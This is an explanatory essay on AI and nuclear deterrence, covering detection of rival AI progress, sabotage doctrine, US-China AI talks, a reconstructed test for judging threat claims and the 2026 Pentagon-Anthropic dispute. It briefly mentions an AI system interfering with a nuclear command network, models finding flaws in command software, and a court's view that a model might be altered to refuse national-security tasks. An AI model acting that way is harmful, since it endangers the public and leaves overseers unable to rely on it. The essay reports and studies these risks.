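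Detecting a rival's progress in AI may be the hardest part of responding to it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that Western weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, whereas progress in AI leaves no such particles. The article also points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its cheap models, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and estimate its power use, and spies can recruit its staff. But photographs do not show what the computers are doing, and a better method might produce a breakthrough in a data centre that rivals already knew about.

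Red lines are also hard to set because the same chips can train an office assistant, a program that designs interceptors or one that searches for missile launchers. AI also improves in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A rival that waits until it is certain of the threat may act too late, but if it acts early, it will be attacking what looks like an ordinary business. States could limit something measurable, such as the computing power at one site, but a developer could spread the work over several sites or find a way to do it with less computing power.

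A state would probably have to sabotage a rival's AI development more than once. Pimpale estimated that China is about seven months behind the United States in AI. If each successful attack delays American developers by three months, China would need three successes to catch up, and the Americans would improve their defences after the first. They might also move the work underground or into secret military sites, which would make later projects harder to detect.

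Every attempt to sabotage a rival's AI project increases the danger of escalation. An American president would probably treat a missile strike on a data centre in Texas as an attack on the country, wherever in the state it stood. Even a cyber attack could spread to military networks that use the same suppliers or cloud services. If China believed that an American project would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it might feel it had to act while they still worked.

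MAIM has some merit despite these problems. A threat does not have to be certain to deter, and a one-in-three chance of losing a project that cost $100 billion might persuade a government to accept limits. Governments may also try sabotage anyway, and agreed rules would then be better than none. But MAIM is more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do than as a way to keep the peace. For a state that worries mainly about its missiles, a few hundred good decoys would be safer than an attack on American data centres.

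### What could reassure a rival?

China would have no way to check an American promise not to use AI to hunt its missile submarines or nuclear launchers, because the software is secret and the United States uses the same satellites to look for conventional missiles. American commanders would also resist any rule that stopped them from searching for launchers that threaten their ships. Such a promise might have some political value, but Chinese planners would be unwise to rely on it.

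Limits on equipment are easier to verify. Pimpale's plan for disarming a rival depends on interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive. On the simplified calculation made earlier, a defender needs about 820 interceptors for each missile fired from one place. With a limit of 1,000, the United States could therefore stop about one missile in a large Chinese salvo from orbit, however good its AI became at finding launchers. Other countries can count satellites, though they might need inspections before launch to know which ones carry interceptors. The obstacle is political, because an American government that has promised a national missile shield is unlikely to accept a limit designed to keep the shield weak.

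Washington could also acknowledge that it is and will remain vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. That would directly address the fear in the Chinese studies without requiring the United States to give up any equipment, although some allies might feel less protected. It might still not satisfy Beijing, because Zhao reports that Chinese officials want to settle the political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons.

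Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone. Agreements so far have been modest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Each government said the next exchange would take place by or in November.

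Just before the announcement, an unofficial group of American and Chinese security experts explained why such a channel might matter. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A quick, honest call could prevent a mistake, provided the caller knew what had happened and the other side believed the explanation.

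In early November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue had been set up and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he described the incident channel as still being established. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. But by early December neither government appeared to have announced that the promised November exchange had taken place or that the channel was working.

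No published description of the dialogue lists the survival of nuclear forces as a topic. According to Clubic, the two countries have held no official talks on AI in nuclear decisions since the 2024 pledge on human control. The United States is also trying to preserve the lead that Chinese researchers fear. It further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to stay ahead, as The Straits Times reported.

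Military contacts have made a little more progress. On 2 and 3 November, American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China has cut such contacts before, suspending a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. If a channel closed during a political dispute, the two sides would be unable to use it when a strange signal in a command network was most likely to cause panic.

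Talks about the weapons themselves have barely begun. The United States and China last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The three-way declaration issued in Shenzhen set out no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points to a possible change in China's position, as Xi's published remarks did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

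The omission may mean little, since Trump said on the morning of the summit that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 warheads, which he said would be "a hard thing to do". That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has.

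## How would officials judge a claim that AI threatens the deterrent?

Suppose an American intelligence officer reports that a Chinese institute has trained software to pick American submarines out of ocean recordings. The safest part of the American deterrent is in danger if the report is true, but reacting to a false report could waste billions of dollars and alarm China for no reason. No government is known to have published a procedure for deciding whether such a report is true, but laws, official standards and past cases show roughly who would examine it and what they would ask.

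### Who would examine the claim

Intelligence agencies would start with the source. They could check whether the institute works for the Chinese navy and whether Chinese ships had begun turning up near American patrols. They would find it harder to learn whether the software works, because a program may exist only on a few computers, where satellites can't photograph it as they can a new submarine in a shipyard. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, points out that China also runs AI models it has not released, so outsiders have a limited view of what those models can do.

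The Navy could test the claim directly, without a copy of the Chinese program. It knows where its own submarines were on any given day, so it could train similar software, run it on old recordings and count the detections and false alarms. A success would settle the matter quickly, but a failure would show only that the American version doesn't work.

Strategic Command could work out the effect of losing part of the deterrent, such as how many warheads would still reach their targets if an enemy sank half the submarines at sea. It and Cyber Command are best placed to judge whether launch orders would get through a damaged network. But Strategic Command has no special knowledge of what a Chinese laboratory can build.

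The nuclear weapons laboratories have large computers and physicists with security clearances. Their parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, already leads some of the government's safety tests of advanced AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Those tests look for nuclear and radiological risks from the models. They don't assess whether AI can find a submarine, but they give the agency some experience with both AI and nuclear risks.

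Generous and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos, want the laboratories to go further and search for ways to defeat American defences. They argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, so the United States has to run them to find out. They think the laboratories' present efforts are too small to prevent a surprise. Their own laboratory would benefit from a larger programme, but the argument is sound for problems where checking an answer takes little computation.

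Outside scientists could review all this work, as the Defense Science Board did for cyber attacks in 2013, if officials let them see the secret data. National Security Council staff would then combine the findings for the president, who would have to approve any major change in how the forces operate.

In October 2026 the White House added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* says the force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so the person who oversees the agencies that would assess a rival's AI also helps to run a policy of keeping America ahead in AI. Those jobs could conflict, because a frightening assessment of China would strengthen the case for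 the policy.

### How analysts express doubt

American intelligence analysts follow a public rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under it, they should describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and say what has changed since their last assessment. The directive also assigns probability ranges to the terms analysts use. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent.

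The lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 per cent. That is low enough for most subjects but not for the deterrent, where a danger of one in 1,000 may justify a large investigation and one in a million may not. An analyst has to use numbers to distinguish the two.

Analysts also state their confidence in a judgement, which is separate from probability and depends on how much good evidence they have. An analyst might judge it very unlikely that China can track American submarines but have low confidence in that judgement because few sources cover the subject. Under the directive, analysts should not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse them. Low confidence is a reason to investigate, because new evidence could change the estimate a great deal.

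Careful wording doesn't make up for bad evidence. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The nuclear case rested partly on aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about such equipment, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and they were right. A claim about AI and submarines could go wrong in the same way if non-specialists outvote the sonar experts.

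### Reviews, a proposed framework and a new committee

Officials could use a fail-safe review to examine claims about the command system. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress called for another in the defence act for 2022.

AI makes fail-safe reviews harder. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model that summarizes intelligence. The organization wants all nuclear states to hold new reviews that account for this. But a fail-safe review examines a country's own weapons and command, so it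 would not reveal whether an enemy can find its submarines.

The risk framework proposed in a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists has the same limit. The memo, by a fellow on a part-time training programme, proposes a standard way to assess AI before the United States uses it in nuclear command or warhead maintenance. Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

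The memo's most useful advice is on testing. It recommends measuring how often a model invents facts when working with realistic military data, since public benchmarks reveal little about that. Testers should also watch operators use the AI when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and should attack the software as an enemy would. An AI model of how warheads age would need less scrutiny than one that interprets missile warnings. The memo also recommends that DARPA and the AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which could add a subcommittee without a new law.

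Congress has given one body a mandate to study rivals' AI. Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for 2026 required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast where advanced AI is heading, including "artificial general intelligence", assess what adversaries may do with it, and develop ways to defend against hostile uses. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

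A claim about AI and the deterrent would fit this mandate, but the section never mentions nuclear weapons. The listed members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, but not the head of Strategic Command or anyone from the nuclear laboratories. The secretary may add representatives. The vice chairman also sits on the Nuclear Weapons Council and could raise one body's concerns with the other.

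As of 30 June, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either step, so both may have happened. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, has to meet only once every three months and expires at the end of 2027. According to his office, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in March to stress the committee's importance and ask for a briefing within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think such pressure may determine whether the committee does serious work or merely produces a report.

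In the same act, Congress ordered a Pentagon team to develop a standard assessment for the department's own AI models by June 2027 and to assess the major ones, meaning those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Software that advises a handful of officers on missile warnings could easily fall below the threshold.

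### A reconstructed test

The seven questions below are a reconstruction, not an official checklist. They are based on the history of the Navy's submarine tests and Team B, the doctrine behind the triad, the legal standard for nuclear command under cyber attack, and the intelligence directive.

1. Has anyone shown the capability, or only argued for it? A sea trial is worth much more than a paper explaining why a detector ought to work.
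2. Did it work against real forces or simulated ones? Real crews hide and make mistakes that a simulation may leave out.
3. Does it reach every leg of the deterrent? A way to find submarines does nothing to bombers, whereas a fault in a shared command network could affect everything.
4. Does it survive countermeasures? The answer should cover cheap ones, such as netting, as well as new weapons.
5. How soon could a rival use it, compared with the time needed to respond?
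6. Can others confirm it? They should have their own data, and ideally no connection to the people who made the claim.
7. Who gains if officials believe it? A motive does not make a claim false, but it makes independent confirmation more valuable.

The answers do not add up to a score. A claim that fails the third question can still be serious, because a rival able to destroy one leg might be tempted to strike in a crisis to limit the damage to itself. But if nobody has demonstrated the threat and a cheap countermeasure would defeat it, the claim should not change how a country operates its nuclear forces.

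### Why two thresholds apply

Officials need far less evidence to investigate a claim than to change how quickly, and on what evidence, the country would launch its nuclear weapons, because launching sooner adds a risk of accidental war whether or not the claim is true.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that if the claim is true, the chance of a nuclear attack over the next ten years rises by one in 1,000, and that the attack would kill 100 million people. Suppose also that any of three responses would remove half of this added danger. Then

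expected deaths prevented = chance the claim is true × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100,000,000 = chance the claim is true × 50,000

The three responses have different costs. An investigation that leads to a simple repair costs $200 million. A hedge, meaning protection bought before anyone knows whether the claim is true, costs $10 billion. Launching sooner costs no money but adds a chance of three in 10,000 of an accidental war on the same scale, or 30,000 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, each response is worthwhile only above a certain probability:

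| Response | Cost | The claim must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $200 million | 0.04 per cent |
| Hedge | $10 billion | 2 per cent |
| Launch sooner | 30,000 expected deaths | 60 per cent |

If officials put the chance at 5 per cent, the investigation would prevent 2,500 expected deaths at the low cost of $80,000 each. Launching sooner would also prevent 2,500 expected deaths but cause 30,000. In the intelligence directive's terms, a claim with "almost no chance" of being true can deserve an investigation, but even a "likely" one may not justify a faster launch.

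The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on the risk of accidental war, which nobody knows. If launching sooner added more than five in 10,000 to that risk, it would do more harm than good even if the claim were certainly true.

In a crisis, the claim might raise the chance of attack by one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The threshold for launching sooner would then fall from 60 to 6 per cent if the risk of an accident stayed the same. That risk would probably rise, however, because false alarms are more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. Officials would do better to investigate such claims in peacetime than to argue about these numbers while missiles are on alert.

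### Three claims put to the test

The table gives short answers for three claims about AI, based on the public evidence.

| Question | AI will expose submarines | Current models can find flaws relevant to nuclear command | A lead in AI will bring a disarming capability by the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown or argued? | Argued, apart from modest gains in sonar | Shown for commercial software | Argued |
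| Real or simulated forces? | No public test against a patrolling fleet | Real products and simulated networks, but no nuclear system | Neither |
| Every leg? | Submarines only | Possibly, through shared command links | Yes, if every step works |
| Survives countermeasures? | Doubtful | Partly, since owners can repair flaws and use separate routes | Only if the rival's AI stays well behind |
| How soon? | Probably not within 20 years, in Stefanick's judgement | Now | 2037 to 2040, if a sufficient lead comes in 2035 |
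| Can others confirm it? | The Navy can, but outsiders cannot | Yes for the models, only governments for their networks | Not yet, though satellites and interceptors would be visible |
| Who gains if it is believed? | Makers of drones and sensors | AI and security companies | AI companies and missile-defence contractors |

The physics makes the submarine claim unlikely, but the stakes are high and replacing a class of submarines takes more than a decade, so the Navy should keep testing new AI against its own boats. If software in a trial followed several submarines for weeks without being given their locations, and with few false alarms, that would be a reason to start hedging. China already has more reason to hedge because it has only six missile submarines, and they may be easier to hear.

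The claim about software flaws is strong enough to justify repairs now. Nobody outside government knows which commercial programs nuclear command uses, but the governments that run it do, and they can use AI to search those programs for flaws before an enemy does. A repair is useful even if no enemy has found the flaw. The claim does not justify launching sooner, because a country that distrusts its warning network has even less reason to launch in response to its warnings.

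A large Chinese lead in AI would threaten the United States, but even Pimpale, who argues that such a lead could let a country disarm its rival, thinks China is behind. American officials should watch for three signs that the claim is coming true: a wide and growing gap between the two countries' AI, a steep fall in a rival's launch costs and the first large orders for interceptors. Chinese officials are on the weaker side of the present gap, so they have good reason to hedge with decoys and better routines for hiding their weapons.

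Generous and colleagues recommend doing more than watching, because American weapons take so long to change that waiting for clear signs of a threat could leave too little time to respond. This is a good argument for designing alternatives early, which is fairly cheap, but a weaker one for building them.

### How the judgement can go wrong

Secrecy prevents people from checking each other's work. An AI specialist without a security clearance can't see the Navy's recordings, and a sonar specialist with one can't discuss them at an AI conference. A rival's silence is a fair reason to run tests, but officials should not treat it as a sign of a breakthrough, as Team B mistakenly did.

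Few people understand both AI and nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts do not know deterrence and nuclear experts do not keep up with the latest AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative agrees, and adds that neither group fully knows where new weaknesses could appear. Recruitment is also slow. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a congressional audit described in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

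Officials may also exaggerate a threat, sometimes without meaning to. A laboratory, a shipbuilder or an AI company can gain from an alarming claim. But OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra, which advertised the model's power, also led the company to restrict access to the cyber abilities it could have sold.

Fear of falling behind can have a similar effect. In January 2026 Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo to the Pentagon that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with a section of the 2026 defence act in which Congress told the department to weigh the disadvantages of slowing AI down against the security risks that doing so would avoid. Hegseth appears to have decided in favour of speed before anyone has made that comparison.

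Officials can also make the opposite error and be complacent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that decades without an accidental war have made nuclear states confident in their procedures, despite many close calls. Generous and colleagues describe a deep reluctance to spend money on protection against threats that may never appear. A department can be alarmist and complacent at the same time if it rushes to buy AI because China might be ahead but leaves most of its oversight posts empty.

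### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed that officials and an AI company can disagree even about what they said to each other. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States.

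Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, gave the first account of the exchange. In early December 2025, Michael reportedly asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were approaching and its AI could stop them. People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract the company had proposed allowed its models to be used for missile defence.

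According to the Washington Post's report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the meeting took place in January and the scenario involved an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official said Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this too. Michael later gave a version of the scenario on a podcast. According to The Republic, he said the Pentagon needed AI for Golden Dome and imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

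Both sides accept that missile defence came up, but they disagree about Amodei's answer, and neither account includes a transcript. The details of the scenario also matter, because an intercontinental missile would leave up to half an hour for a telephone call, while Michael's version leaves a minute and a half. The conversation was about shooting missiles down, not firing American ones. A senior defence official told the Post that a human would remain in the loop on any decision to use nuclear weapons and that no policy to change this was under consideration.

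Under the reconstructed test, the most important question is whether Claude could help to stop a missile. Both sides assumed in their exchange that it could, and neither has described a trial in which it did. Amodei's wider objection was that current AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and engineers could test that claim.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Emails released in court that summer showed a broader quarrel over who decides how the military uses advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

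The courts have split over whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks.

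The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems. Yet MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin noted the government was still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Officials who want to know what the best models could do to a nuclear command network need access to those models, including ones made by companies they don't trust.
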